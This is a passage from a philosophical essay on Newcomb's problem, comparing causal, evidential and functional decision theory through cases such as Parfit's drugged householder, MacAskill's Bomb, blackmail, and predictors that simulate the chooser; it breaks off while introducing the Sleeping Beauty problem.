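Newcomb's Revenge isn't decision-determined in Yudkowsky's sense, because the payoff depends on what you would do in a problem you may never face. Yudkowsky could therefore say that a one-boxer's losses in it don't count against her rationality. Schwarz doesn't see why it is less fair than Newcomb's original problem. Fairness doesn't matter to an agent choosing a disposition, since she will lose the money whether or not the problem is fair.

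The better reply is that vengeful predictors are rare. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, and that this rewards those who would pass up some money. Hardly anyone punishes people for being trustworthy. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and he suspects that Newcomb-like problems look common only if we assume that people care about little besides money.

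## Does approving of a disposition make its acts rational?

A two-boxer can agree that she ought to rewrite herself as a one-boxer before the predictor examines her. She denies only that this makes it rational to leave the thousand dollars behind when she chooses. On her view, it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that we can assess characters, motives and rules as well as acts, and that a causal decision theorist can ask which characters, motives, rules and acts have the best effects. For example, refusing to cooperate may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but a cooperative person is still the right sort of person to be, because other people can often tell what you are like.

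A one-boxer who relies on reflective consistency therefore needs a principle that anyone who approves of a disposition must also approve of the acts it leads to. Two-boxers have counterexamples to the obvious versions of this principle.

### The man who made himself mad

The best-known case is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who will need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he means it.

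The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some. Soon he reels about the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to go on. Threats are useless against someone in this state, so the robber can only run away.

It was rational for the man to take the drug, and it would be irrational for him to cure himself while the robber is still there. But what he does under its influence is crazy. Parfit calls such cases "rational irrationality" and concludes that we should reject the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it.

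Gauthier, who held that acts are rational if they come from an advantageous disposition, replied that the crazy acts do some good, since they convince the robber that threats won't work. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) removes this benefit by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them helps nobody, but Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational.

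A one-boxer may object that her case is different, because the drug destroys the man's ability to reason, whereas she leaves the thousand after thinking clearly about it. Another of Parfit's examples avoids this difference. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One makes the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, which makes threatening him pointless. Then the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The freed man knows that the bomber always carries out his threats, so he will die if he refuses. Is it rational for him to refuse?

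Gauthier at first held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He later held that you should act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the man's life some time ago. Acquiring it would then have been good for him overall, and under Gauthier's revised view he would still have to die for a coconut.

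The one-boxer can also point out that the man's disposition has just failed him, while hers has probably put a million dollars in the box. But a two-boxer will say that neither disposition can bring any further benefit, and that following hers now can only cost her money. Parfit argues that an advantageous policy needs only the disposition or intention, and that the acts are "unwelcome side-effects". Against a good predictor you can't reliably have the disposition without the acts, so the one-boxer is right that the cost comes with the policy, but it doesn't follow that paying it is rational.

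### Theories that recommend their own replacement

The argument about rewriting yourself also seems to count against CDT, since it implies that anyone who follows CDT should make themselves stop following it. Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if everyone who follows it should make themselves believe some other theory. He denies that this is a defect, because a theory about rationality is meant to be true, and it may be true even if believing it would be bad for you.

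His own example is the self-interest theory, on which the rational act is the one that is best for you. If nobody could deceive anybody, people would make agreements only with those who keep their promises even at a loss. You might then have to believe that keeping such promises is rational. You might even pay a hypnotist to give you this belief and make you forget the visit, but that wouldn't make the belief true.

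Parfit's objection to inferring that the new belief is true, which he credited to Shelly Kagan in 2001, applies equally to Newcomb's problem. If CDT is true, taking one box on Wednesday is irrational. If CDT is false, it doesn't matter what a person should do on Monday according to CDT. Either way, Monday's calculation doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

Ethics has a familiar parallel. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. But as MacAskill notes, learning that utilitarianism is true may lead someone to do less good, perhaps because others notice that she treats them as means to an end. She may do more good by keeping promises and standing by her friends without calculating. Philosophers don't generally think this refutes utilitarianism, because a standard for judging acts needn't be a good procedure for making decisions. The parallel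 with Newcomb's problem is fairly close, since the trouble in both cases comes from how others respond to the kind of person you are.

A one-boxer can't refute CDT merely by showing that it is self-effacing. She also needs the premise that a correct theory of rational choice would recommend itself. Many people find that premise attractive, and Parfit admits that it is natural to hope the truth is so simple. But two-boxers are at least as attracted to the principle that you should never knowingly choose the act that leaves you worse off, and CDT satisfies that principle.

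### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can also argue without mentioning dispositions, by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, who had concluded that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly", irrational people will be rich. Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", since the act doesn't cause the reward.

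According to Schwarz in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, the standard response is that one-boxers do tend to do better, but not because they choose better. Someone who inherits a fortune and wastes a little of it may still be richer than someone who inherits nothing and invests well. Similarly, the two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) concludes that the sign of rationality is creating wealth over the long run rather than having it.

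You might expect one-boxers to agree at least that a predictor *could* make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. Lewis shows that an evidentialist needn't agree. He imagines a predictor who puts the million in the closed box only if it expects you to make the choice that is irrational under EDT, whichever that is. Let a be your credence that the million is there if you take one box, and b your credence that it is there if you take both. Under EDT you should take one box if a is greater than b + 0.001, and both boxes if it is smaller. There are three possibilities:

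- If one-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it, so a is close to 1 and b close to 0. But then one-boxing is rational.
- If two-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards that, so a is close to 0 and b close to 1. But then two-boxing is rational.
- If the two acts are equally good, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million, so a and b are both close to 0. But then two-boxing is better by $1,000.

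Each possibility contradicts itself, so there can be no such predictor. An evidentialist can never expect the rational choice to leave her poor, because if she expected the other choice to make her rich enough, that choice would be the rational one. She can therefore keep treating the one-boxers' millions as proof that they are right, while two-boxers continue to deny that the money proves anything, a disagreement Lewis calls a standoff.

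One-boxers also object to the word "irrationality". Yudkowsky calls the problem decision-determined, arguing that the reward doesn't depend on how you reach your choice. Someone who one-boxes because they accept evidential decision theory gets the same reward as someone who does it to keep a promise. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that MacAskill quotes, call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. If Newcomb's problem is fair, two-boxers can't blame their smaller winnings on a predictor who is prejudiced against their theory.

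This rejoinder works against the suggestion that the game is rigged against a style of reasoning, but it doesn't show that two-boxers choose badly. The payoff depends on the predictor's forecast as well as the choice. If the predictor is wrong, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000 and a one-boxer gets nothing. MacAskill adds that Yudkowsky and Soares can't say exactly which problems are fair. He also argues that it begs the question to claim that one theory yields the most expected utility in the classic cases, because the theories disagree about how to calculate it.

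The two-boxers' answer relies on what they *would* have got by taking one box. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether such a comparison can justify anything by itself. A businessman might want only to make more than his rival would have made in his place, which he thinks is $1 million. He then has a reason to turn down $900,000, but no reason to prefer a $3 million deal to a $2 million one. The comparison guides him only by giving him an ordinary aim, to make more than $1 million. The paper argues that the two-boxer's comparison gives her no ordinary aim that she wouldn't also achieve by taking one box. But once she has decided to take both, she believes that the closed box is empty, and she can say that her aim is to leave with more than nothing. The paper answers that she still can't deny that she will get a million *if* she takes one box. She can reply that she *would* get nothing,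 which brings back Lewis's standoff.

### The friend who can see into the box

Two-boxers also have a consistency principle, which Schwarz calls General Preference Reflection in the 2021 post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. Under this principle, if you would prefer act A to act B whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, you should prefer A before you learn the answer.

Nozick imagines a friend who can see into the closed box and wants you to take both boxes. You don't need such a friend, because you already know what he would say.

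Pollock used the same reasoning about the genetic test, and Ahmed replied that, before the test, your choice is still evidence about the result. Schwarz accepts that the principle fails if preferring A to B means that A would be better news. He thinks the principle remains very plausible if the preference means that A is more worth choosing, and he concludes that the two meanings are different.

He also connects the principle with keeping to a plan. Suppose you tell the organisers that you will take one box. They then show you what is in the closed box and let you switch to both for a dollar. If you would prefer two boxes whatever you saw, you will pay the dollar. So you won't carry out the plan you liked best at the start, which was to choose one box and never switch. This is awkward for a one-boxer who complained that two-boxers would want to bind themselves in advance. She can avoid it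 by being resolute and refusing to switch, but then she has to leave the thousand dollars after seeing what is in both boxes.

Ahmed has a counterexample to the principle. You can buy a suit of armour before tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. You care far more about surviving than about drinking, so you should obviously buy the armour. Suppose a time traveller then tells you whether you will survive. If you are going to die, armour is a waste of money, and if you are going to live, you don't need it. Either way, it seems you should buy the drink, so a better-informed friend would give you bad advice.

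Schwarz doesn't find this persuasive. If you learn that you will die and decide against armour, you should think it quite likely that armour would have stopped the fatal blow, so you should regret your decision. If you learn that you will live and you expect to wear armour, the armour may well be what saves you. So it isn't true that you should prefer the drink whatever you hear. Ahmed's reasoning resembles that of a student who decides not to study because she will either pass or fail anyway. It goes wrong because the armour affects whether you survive. Your choice of boxes doesn't affect what your friend sees, so even someone convinced by the armour case could keep a version of the principle limited to facts that your act can't influence.

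Consistency therefore favours one box if you defer to your earlier self and two if you defer to your better-informed self. We usually defer to people because they know more than we do, but your earlier self knew no more than you do now. Her preference made sense for her because she could still influence the forecast, but a two-boxer will ask why it should bind you now that you can't.

### The bomb

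In Newcomb's problem, acting on the better disposition costs at most $1,000. MacAskill describes a case, which he calls Bomb, where acting on it kills you. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you. If she expected you to take the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. If she expected you to take the left box, she left it empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box and therefore put the bomb in the left one. You have a happy life, nobody else is left in the universe, and no one will ever predict your choices again.

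MacAskill says that you should pay the $100 under both CDT and EDT. But suppose you choose a policy in advance, and you would pay up to V dollars to avoid burning to death. If you always take the right box, you lose $100 every time. If you always take the left box, even when you see a bomb in it, you lose nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, so your expected loss is V/10²⁴ dollars. Going left is the better policy as long as V is below 10²⁶. If V is $10 million, the expected loss is far less than a trillionth of a cent.

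Someone who acts as she would earlier have wanted to act should therefore take the left box and burn. MacAskill is criticizing functional decision theory, a form of the shared-computation account, which also implies that she should take the left box. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act will lead to, you should choose the one with the best result.

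Abram Demski defended the policy in a comment on MacAskill's post. He argues that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across the whole process. In Bomb, that process almost never puts a bomb in front of someone who would go left. MacAskill objects that if we judge by our earlier expectations, we should order avocado sandwiches because we once expected to like them, even after tasting both avocado and hummus and preferring hummus. Demski answers that a policy can take account of what you learn, and that the best one is to order whichever sandwich you like. Following the best policy therefore usually leads to the same choice as acting on your latest information. The choices differ in cases like Bomb, where someone has responded to the policy itself.

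Demski is right that going left is the better policy, but MacAskill can agree and still deny that you should go left when you can see the bomb and know you will burn. A defender of going left might compare the victim to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler can't get her money back, while the person looking at the bomb can still save her life for $100.

Another commenter asks what the *simulated* chooser sees. If she sees no bomb, she goes left, and the predictor leaves the left box empty. A real chooser who then sees a bomb can tell that the predictor has made its one mistake. She can go right, and she loses nothing by having a policy of going right when she sees a bomb. The conflict arises only if the simulated chooser sees a bomb too.

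In that version, on the simulation account, you may be the copy. If you are someone who would go left, the original hardly ever sees a bomb and the copy always does, so you are almost certainly the copy, and going left saves the original $100. If you are someone who would go right, both choosers see a bomb, and going left would give you about an even chance of burning to save somebody $100. MacAskill rules out the first line of reasoning by stipulating that you are certain what your act will cause. If the predictor doesn't use simulation, a one-boxer who relies on reflective consistency alone can't argue that you may be the copy. She must accept that you should go left and burn, or explain why she follows her earlier self's policy only when she loses little by it.

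*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that the intuitions behind such policies come from something like cooperating with your past self, and that we shouldn't force them into a decision theory. The post claims that this gives exactly the same recommendations in practice. A two-boxer could accept much of this. Cooperating with your past self may be admirable, as keeping a promise that leaves you worse off is, without being the way to get the most money.

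### Is the decision one long process?

Viger and colleagues reject the division between disposition and act that all these objections depend on. They argue that your psychology at the time of the predictor's interview causes both the forecast and your choice, and they treat everything from the interview to the moment you take the boxes as a single decision process.

To develop their comparison with a golf swing, they imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who wants to stop swinging as soon as she has hit the ball. She reasons that if she has hit it well, she doesn't need to follow through, and if she has hit it badly, following through won't help. She keeps hitting bad shots, because the human body may be unable to produce the first half of a good swing without the second. They think the dominance argument for taking two boxes makes the same mistake.

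They therefore deny that a one-boxer would have left with $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. She would have needed a different psychology to choose differently, and the predictor would have noticed. They agree that if a contestant falls ill and a friend takes her place, the friend should take both boxes, since the predictor never examined the friend.

Neal objected that people can reconsider after the predictor has acted. Viger and colleagues expect them to, perhaps several times, but argue that a last-minute change of mind is also predictable. Someone might convince herself that she will take one box, conclude that the predictor must expect this too, and then take both. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left the closed box empty.

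That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to outwit the predictor, but Neal doesn't need to claim that you can. The golfer's plan to stop early changes her swing before she hits the ball, whereas second thoughts in front of the boxes don't change anything the predictor saw. They may show that you were never a committed one-boxer, in which case the closed box is probably empty and taking only that box won't fill it.

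Viger and colleagues also imagine a game in which lifting the lid of the $1,000 box has a 99% chance of dropping the million through a trap door. They suspect that few two-boxers would take the thousand, and they think Newcomb's problem is closer to this game than two-boxers admit. But in this game lifting the lid causes the loss, so a causal decision theorist would leave the thousand too. Under CDT, taking it first is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000, while leaving it is worth $1,000,000.

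A common cause isn't, by itself, a reason to take one box either. Susan's lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and most people think she should smoke. Viger and colleagues would say that your choice of boxes is different because it is part of a rational process that the predictor can foresee. But in Neal's version, the lesion works by influencing how people reason, so Susan's decision to smoke is part of such a process too. Viger and colleagues leave open which other common-cause cases they would treat the same way.

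## Can a shared computation do the work without a conscious copy?

Both the simulation account and the shared-computation account can be called "computationalist", but only the simulation account requires you to wonder whether you are the copy. The shared-computation account relies on the fact that the predictor had to evaluate the same computation that produces your choice. You can accept this account while knowing that you are not the copy and believing that the predictor's model has no experiences.

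Yudkowsky developed an early version called timeless decision theory, in which a person treats her decision as the output of an abstract process that may also run elsewhere. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present the best-known version, FDT, as an alternative to both CDT and EDT. A function assigns an output to each input, as addition assigns 7,336 to the pair 6,288 and 1,048. A decision function takes someone's beliefs and goals as input and outputs an act. Under FDT, you should ask which *output of your decision function* would have the best results, not which act would.

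### Two calculators

Suppose two people use calculators to add 6,288 and 1,048. Both calculators display 7,336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function, meaning that if the sum had been different, both displays would have been different. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such connection, because if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

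On this view, an accurate forecast and your choice are like the displays of two calculators doing the same calculation. The predictor has to work out what your decision function returns, and she could do so with a mental picture of you, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the connection is weaker but still there, just as you can learn something about one calculator from another that occasionally goes wrong.

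### Newcomb's problem as a graph

To make this precise, Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. You draw a graph with a node for each relevant fact and arrows from causes to effects. To work out an act's effects, you set the node for your choice to that act, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate only the nodes you can reach from it by following the arrows.

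A causal decision theorist's graph has a node for her predisposition, with one arrow to her act and another to the forecast. The forecast determines what is in the closed box, and the contents of that box and her act together determine her winnings. She sets the node for her act, and no arrow leads from there to the forecast. Setting it therefore does not change her credence that the million is in the closed box, so she takes both boxes.

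In the FDT graph, a node for the output of her decision function takes the place of the predisposition. It has arrows to both the act and the forecast, and it is the node she sets. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she reasons as follows:

1. Set the output to one-boxing. She then takes one box, and the predictor expected this with probability 0.99. The expected value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.
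2. Set the output to two-boxing. She then takes both boxes, and the predictor wrongly expected one-boxing with probability 0.01. The expected value is 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000.
3. The first value is higher, so she takes one box.

These are the same sums as in the evidential calculation, so the threshold is again an accuracy of 0.5005. The calculation does not assume that the act affects the earlier forecast.

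Someone who reasons like this will be 99% sure that the million is in the closed box, but she still won't change her mind and take the thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to set the output to two-boxing, and the closed box is probably empty in the situation she then imagines.

They also use the graph against the dominance argument. In their view, a two-boxer who holds the forecast fixed while varying the act is like someone who imagines a working calculator displaying 3,159 although the sum is still 7,336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theorists don't imagine anything this odd. When they consider taking one box, they imagine their decision function returning one-boxing and hold only the forecast fixed. He seems right. The two sides can agree that the decision function changes along with the act,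 and disagree only about whether to imagine a different forecast too.

### Why the smoking lesion is different

The calculations match the evidential ones in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking lesion. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain why they would reject the dominant act in Newcomb's problem but take it in cases like Susan's. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cases by asking whether a causal decision theorist would bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but she wouldn't bind herself to give up smoking, however early she could do so, because not smoking wouldn't improve her health.

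When a predictor reasons about what Susan's decision function will return, the FDT graph has an arrow from the function's output to the forecast. A lesion involves no such reasoning, so the graph has no arrow from the output to the cancer. Susan's risk of cancer is the same whichever output she sets, so she should smoke. Neal thinks FDT should also imply that she should smoke in his changed story, where the lesion influences which decision rule people follow. Other people in that story may share her decision function, but what they do makes no difference to her.

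### Doing without the copy

On the simulation account, your act affects either the forecast or the real choice of boxes, but not both, and the causal calculation gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500. On the shared-computation account, a single output determines both, so the advantage is close to $999,000 when the predictor is nearly perfect.

The shared-computation account also does not require three of the simulation account's assumptions. The model can be a zombie or a page of notes. The chooser can be certain that she is the original, with a self-locating credence s of zero. She can also be completely selfish, because she is the one who will receive the million.

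But the predictor must evaluate the function for the right input. Neal imagines a simulation good enough to be conscious but crude enough for the copy to notice that the room isn't real. He thinks the copy should take one box and the original should take both, which would make the predictor inaccurate. FDT gives the same verdict, since an obviously fake room and a real room are different inputs. The copy's choice in the fake room then doesn't depend on yours in the real one, so you lose nothing by taking the thousand.

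### Modest predictors

The account is most useful for predictors who couldn't contain a copy of you. Soares gives the example of Omicron, a predictor who can't tell what you would draw if handed a pen but can easily tell whether you will one-box. Your drawing would depend on many of your memories and habits, but if you choose between the boxes by a short calculation about money, Omicron needs to understand only that calculation. Nothing in her model remembers your childhood or feels the chair you are sitting on, so you can't reasonably wonder whether you are in it.

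A predictor doesn't need to go through your reasoning step by step. You can tell from the last digits of 6,288 and 1,048 that any working calculator will display an even sum, without adding the numbers yourself. Similarly, a predictor could read an AI's program, see that it follows FDT, and conclude that it one-boxes without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone who can follow their argument can predict what an agent who accepts it will do.

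This means the account applies better to some people than to others. Someone who decides by counting the letters in a half-remembered name, as in Aaronson's story, is using far more of her mind than Omicron can model. The same goes for someone still torn between decision theories. Omicron may know what each theory implies without knowing which one she will accept. In that case the forecast doesn't depend on which theory she accepts, so the shared computation gives her no reason to accept one that recommends one-boxing.

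### When the agent can simulate the predictor

A difficulty arises when the agent is the better forecaster. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) cites a LessWrong post that introduced this problem as "agent simulates predictor". Suppose the predictor has little computing power and makes her forecast by reasoning in general terms about how the agent decides. The agent is an AI with enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full, and it does so before choosing, so it learns what the forecast was.

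If the agent now treats the forecast as a settled fact, it should take both boxes, because that is worth $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. The predictor can work out that such an agent will take both boxes, so she leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent with the same decision theory, unable to simulate the predictor, would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

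One answer is that if the simulation reveals a settled forecast, the agent's own decision must be settled too. Its real choice came earlier, when it adopted its way of deciding, and it should have made that choice with the predictor in mind. Another answer is to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. If the result of the simulation counts as an observation, the policy "take one box whatever the simulation shows" earns the million.

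But the result isn't an ordinary observation, because the agent deduced it from facts it already had. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop deducing and pick a policy. If it stops too early, it may not realise that anyone has modelled it, and if it stops too late, it already knows the forecast. No human could simulate a good predictor this way, so the problem hardly affects the advice to a person in front of the boxes. It does show that "set the output and see what follows" is incomplete as a method until it specifies what the agent may already have worked out.

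### What if the function had a different output?

A function's outputs are a matter of logic, so if your decision function returns one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, it could not have returned two-boxing, just as 6,288 + 1,048 could not have been 3,159. Yet the second step of the calculation requires you to suppose that it did. Philosophers call this kind of supposition a *counterpossible*, and they have no agreed account of what would be true if one held. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this is FDT's main disadvantage compared with CDT. Their calculation works once you have the graph, but nobody has a general method for finding out where the arrows go.

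Defenders of FDT reply that people often reason about what would follow from something that may be impossible. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, although nobody knows whether that supposition is contradictory. Defenders add that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow question about how a forecast of its act would change if its output changed.

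Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, raises several problems with this:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows, and from a contradiction everything follows. By that standard, if FDT implied two-boxing, the closed box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
- Someone who is certain of basic arithmetic but supposes that a function has the wrong output no longer has credences that obey the laws of probability.
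- It is unclear what else to hold fixed. If your function had a different output here, would it also have a different output in other problems? If so, you might have to choose an act because of the benefits of a different act somewhere else.

The comparison with mathematicians holds only while you are still deliberating. They don't know whether the claim about primes is true, so they are exploring something that may be true. You are in much the same position when you don't yet know what you will choose. Once you see where your reasoning is leading, you have to suppose something you know to be false to consider the alternative. This matters less in Newcomb's problem than elsewhere, because we are told how the forecast varies with your choice. It matters a great deal when a predictor's reasoning only partly resembles yours and we aren't told what depends on what.

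Schwarz also suggests avoiding impossible suppositions by asking what would be the case if you were the kind of agent who takes one box here. Such agents exist, so being one is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor is forecasting the function the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This is a problem only if you insist on supposing that you still follow FDT, and Schwarz sees no reason to do so.

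His suggestion works well with a predictor who has examined you, since a different kind of person would have made a different impression on it. But it seems to fail with a psychological twin, because she would still be exactly as she is if you had been a different kind of person. So anyone who wants to cooperate with her because you share a computation still needs the impossible supposition.

### Is the theory about your options?

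Schwarz's main objection would remain even if someone solved these technical problems. An agent following causal decision theory asks what would happen if she chose a certain act, whereas an agent following FDT asks what would happen if FDT recommended that act. Schwarz thinks the answer to the second question may have little to do with what the agent can now bring about.

Schwarz imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you if it became public, and that a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it quiet. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict you would then probably have left you alone. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," Schwarz replies. In this case the blackmailer predicted you wrongly, and you can either pay a dollar or face ruin. Newcomb's problem has the same structure for a two-boxer, because she can't choose whether the opaque box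 is full, only whether to take the thousand.

Defenders of FDT answer that people who would refuse rarely receive the threat. Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow FDT may therefore often do better on average. But he thinks it is fairer to compare how the theories do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He admits he can't prove this is the right test. The same disagreement arises in the Bomb case, where the better policy leads someone to burn.

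Another of his examples doesn't involve a predictor. A man is wondering whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT implied that people in this position shouldn't have children, the man would probably never have been born. Under FDT he should therefore have children and be miserable.

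A commenter replied that the story is impossible if every generation is certain to make the same choice, because each man's misery would depend on an endless line of fathers. Schwarz answered that he meant the father only *probably* chose as the son does, which makes the story possible. This example seems more damaging than the blackmail case, because being known to refuse blackmail has an obvious use, while no one is watching what the son will do and his father's decision is long past. Someone who one-boxes because of a shared computation must either accept that the son should have children or explain why a shared computation matters when a predictor uses it but not when a father does.

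### A decision that comes before the forecast

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) uses a similar graph to justify one-boxing within CDT, without supposing anything impossible. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think it was "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

He begins with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, you keep the money whether or not you drink. But by noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

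Spohn replies that most decision theorists conflate an act with the decision to do it. Once you separate them, the graph has a node for tonight's decision, with arrows to the scanner's reading and to what you do at noon. A real decision includes a refusal to reconsider, so at noon you carry it out. If you decide tonight to drink, you get $10,000 and a few bad hours, which is better than neither, so CDT favours deciding to drink.

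He draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with your decision as a common cause of the forecast and the act. All the arrows are causal. He calls this a *reflexive* decision model because the agent's decision appears in it. He argues that if you simplify the graph by removing the decision node, you must add an arrow from the act to the forecast. This arrow shows only that the two have a common cause, though it looks like backward causation.

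The argument depends on the decision itself influencing the forecast. Ellery Eells, a defender of EDT, had drawn a different graph in which an unknown earlier factor influences both the forecast and your decision. As in the tickle defence, once you know your own beliefs and desires, you learn nothing new about that factor from your act, so you should take both boxes. Spohn agrees that someone with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer should smoke. But if the *desire* to smoke caused cancer by some other route, he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire and so wouldn't smoke.

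People in Newcomb's problem usually start deliberating only when they are in front of the boxes, so it is unclear how their decision could already have influenced the predictor. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one box all along, and that deliberation only reveals this. He compares it to your long-held belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you may never have thought about. He concedes that this may be the weak point of his account. Neal objects, as he does to Viger and colleagues, that people can reconsider.

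Neal's objection seems right about anyone who has never thought about the problem. Before you read this section, you would have answered 7,336 if asked for the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, but you hadn't worked it out. Similarly, being someone who *would* decide to take one box is different from having decided. On the shared-computation account, this difference doesn't matter, because your decision doesn't have to come before the forecast, just as the sum is the same whether you work it out today or someone else did so yesterday.

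### Between a conscious copy and a list of categories

Neal's own objection to FDT is that it may rarely recommend a different choice from CDT. He thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of your thoughts would be conscious, in which case CDT also recommends taking one box. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, it doesn't model your decision function, so FDT may also recommend taking both boxes. FDT's followers would then end up poorer than evidentialists, although its defenders recommend it because its followers end up richer. Neal asks whether a predictor's model of you could be too accurate to be a mere category but not accurate enough to be conscious.

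He considers one way the category predictor might still count. Its statistics come from earlier participants, some of whom may have used the same decision function as you. Suppose it predicts that you will do whatever most people in your category did. If 40% of them reason exactly as you do, and the others split evenly, then your shared output decides whether 70% or 30% of the category took one box, and so whether your closed box is full. If only 1% reason as you do, that output will hardly ever decide what the majority did. Neal calls this way of thinking "rather extravagant". It also requires a rule for when two people's reasoning counts as the same function, which FDT's defenders haven't supplied.

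Omicron is a better answer to his question. She understands a short piece of your reasoning, which is more than a category but much less than a mind. A human psychologist may be in between as well, if her interview reveals something about how you think. Let t be the probability that her forecast follows the output of your reasoning, and suppose that otherwise it depends on things your reasoning doesn't control, such as your age. Setting your output to one-boxing rather than two-boxing then gains you

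t × 1,000,000 − 1,000

dollars on average, which is positive whenever t is above 0.001. If you accept the shared-computation account, a chance of more than one in a thousand that the psychologist's forecast follows your reasoning is enough for you to take one box.

Neal could accept that such predictors exist and still reject the conclusion, as his view of the prisoner's dilemma shows. Both prisoners are conscious, they may reason alike, and each knows which one she is. Under FDT they should cooperate, but Neal thinks two purely selfish prisoners should each refuse, because neither can affect what the other does. He would say the same about Omicron, whose forecast is finished before you sit down. So FDT does give different advice from CDT in the cases between his two extremes, but this helps a one-boxer only if she can first show that she is choosing a function's output and not just her own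 act.

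## When do the accounts agree, and when do they give different advice?

Suppose you have had years to become a one-boxer. A predictor then scans you, runs a conscious copy that can't tell it isn't the original, and fills the boxes according to what the copy does. On all three accounts, you should take one box. They can give different advice if the predictor doesn't create a mind, if it scanned you before you had the chance to become a one-boxer, or if the copy can tell what it is.

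Cooper and colleagues studied how closely the simulation account matches the best advance policy, the rule of choice with the highest expected payoff when judged before the problem begins. They asked whether a causal decision theorist can always find reasonable beliefs about who she might be that let her follow that policy. They treated a policy as evidence about the forecast, as an evidentialist would, so for their purposes it didn't matter whether the predictor acts before or after the agent could have changed herself.

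### A predictor that tosses a coin

The psychologist who is right 75% of the time doesn't copy anyone. But Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor with the same accuracy that sometimes does:

1. It tosses a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, it fills the closed box with a probability of 1/2, whatever you are like.
3. If the coin lands tails, it runs a copy of you and fills the closed box only if the copy takes one box.

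It is right half the time after heads and every time after tails, so its accuracy is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75. As with the psychologist, the best policy to adopt in advance is to take one box, which has an expected value of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both.

When you face the boxes, you don't know how the coin landed. There is one chooser after heads and two after tails. Philosophers disagree about what you should believe in this position, and usually discuss the question as the *Sleeping Beauty* problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

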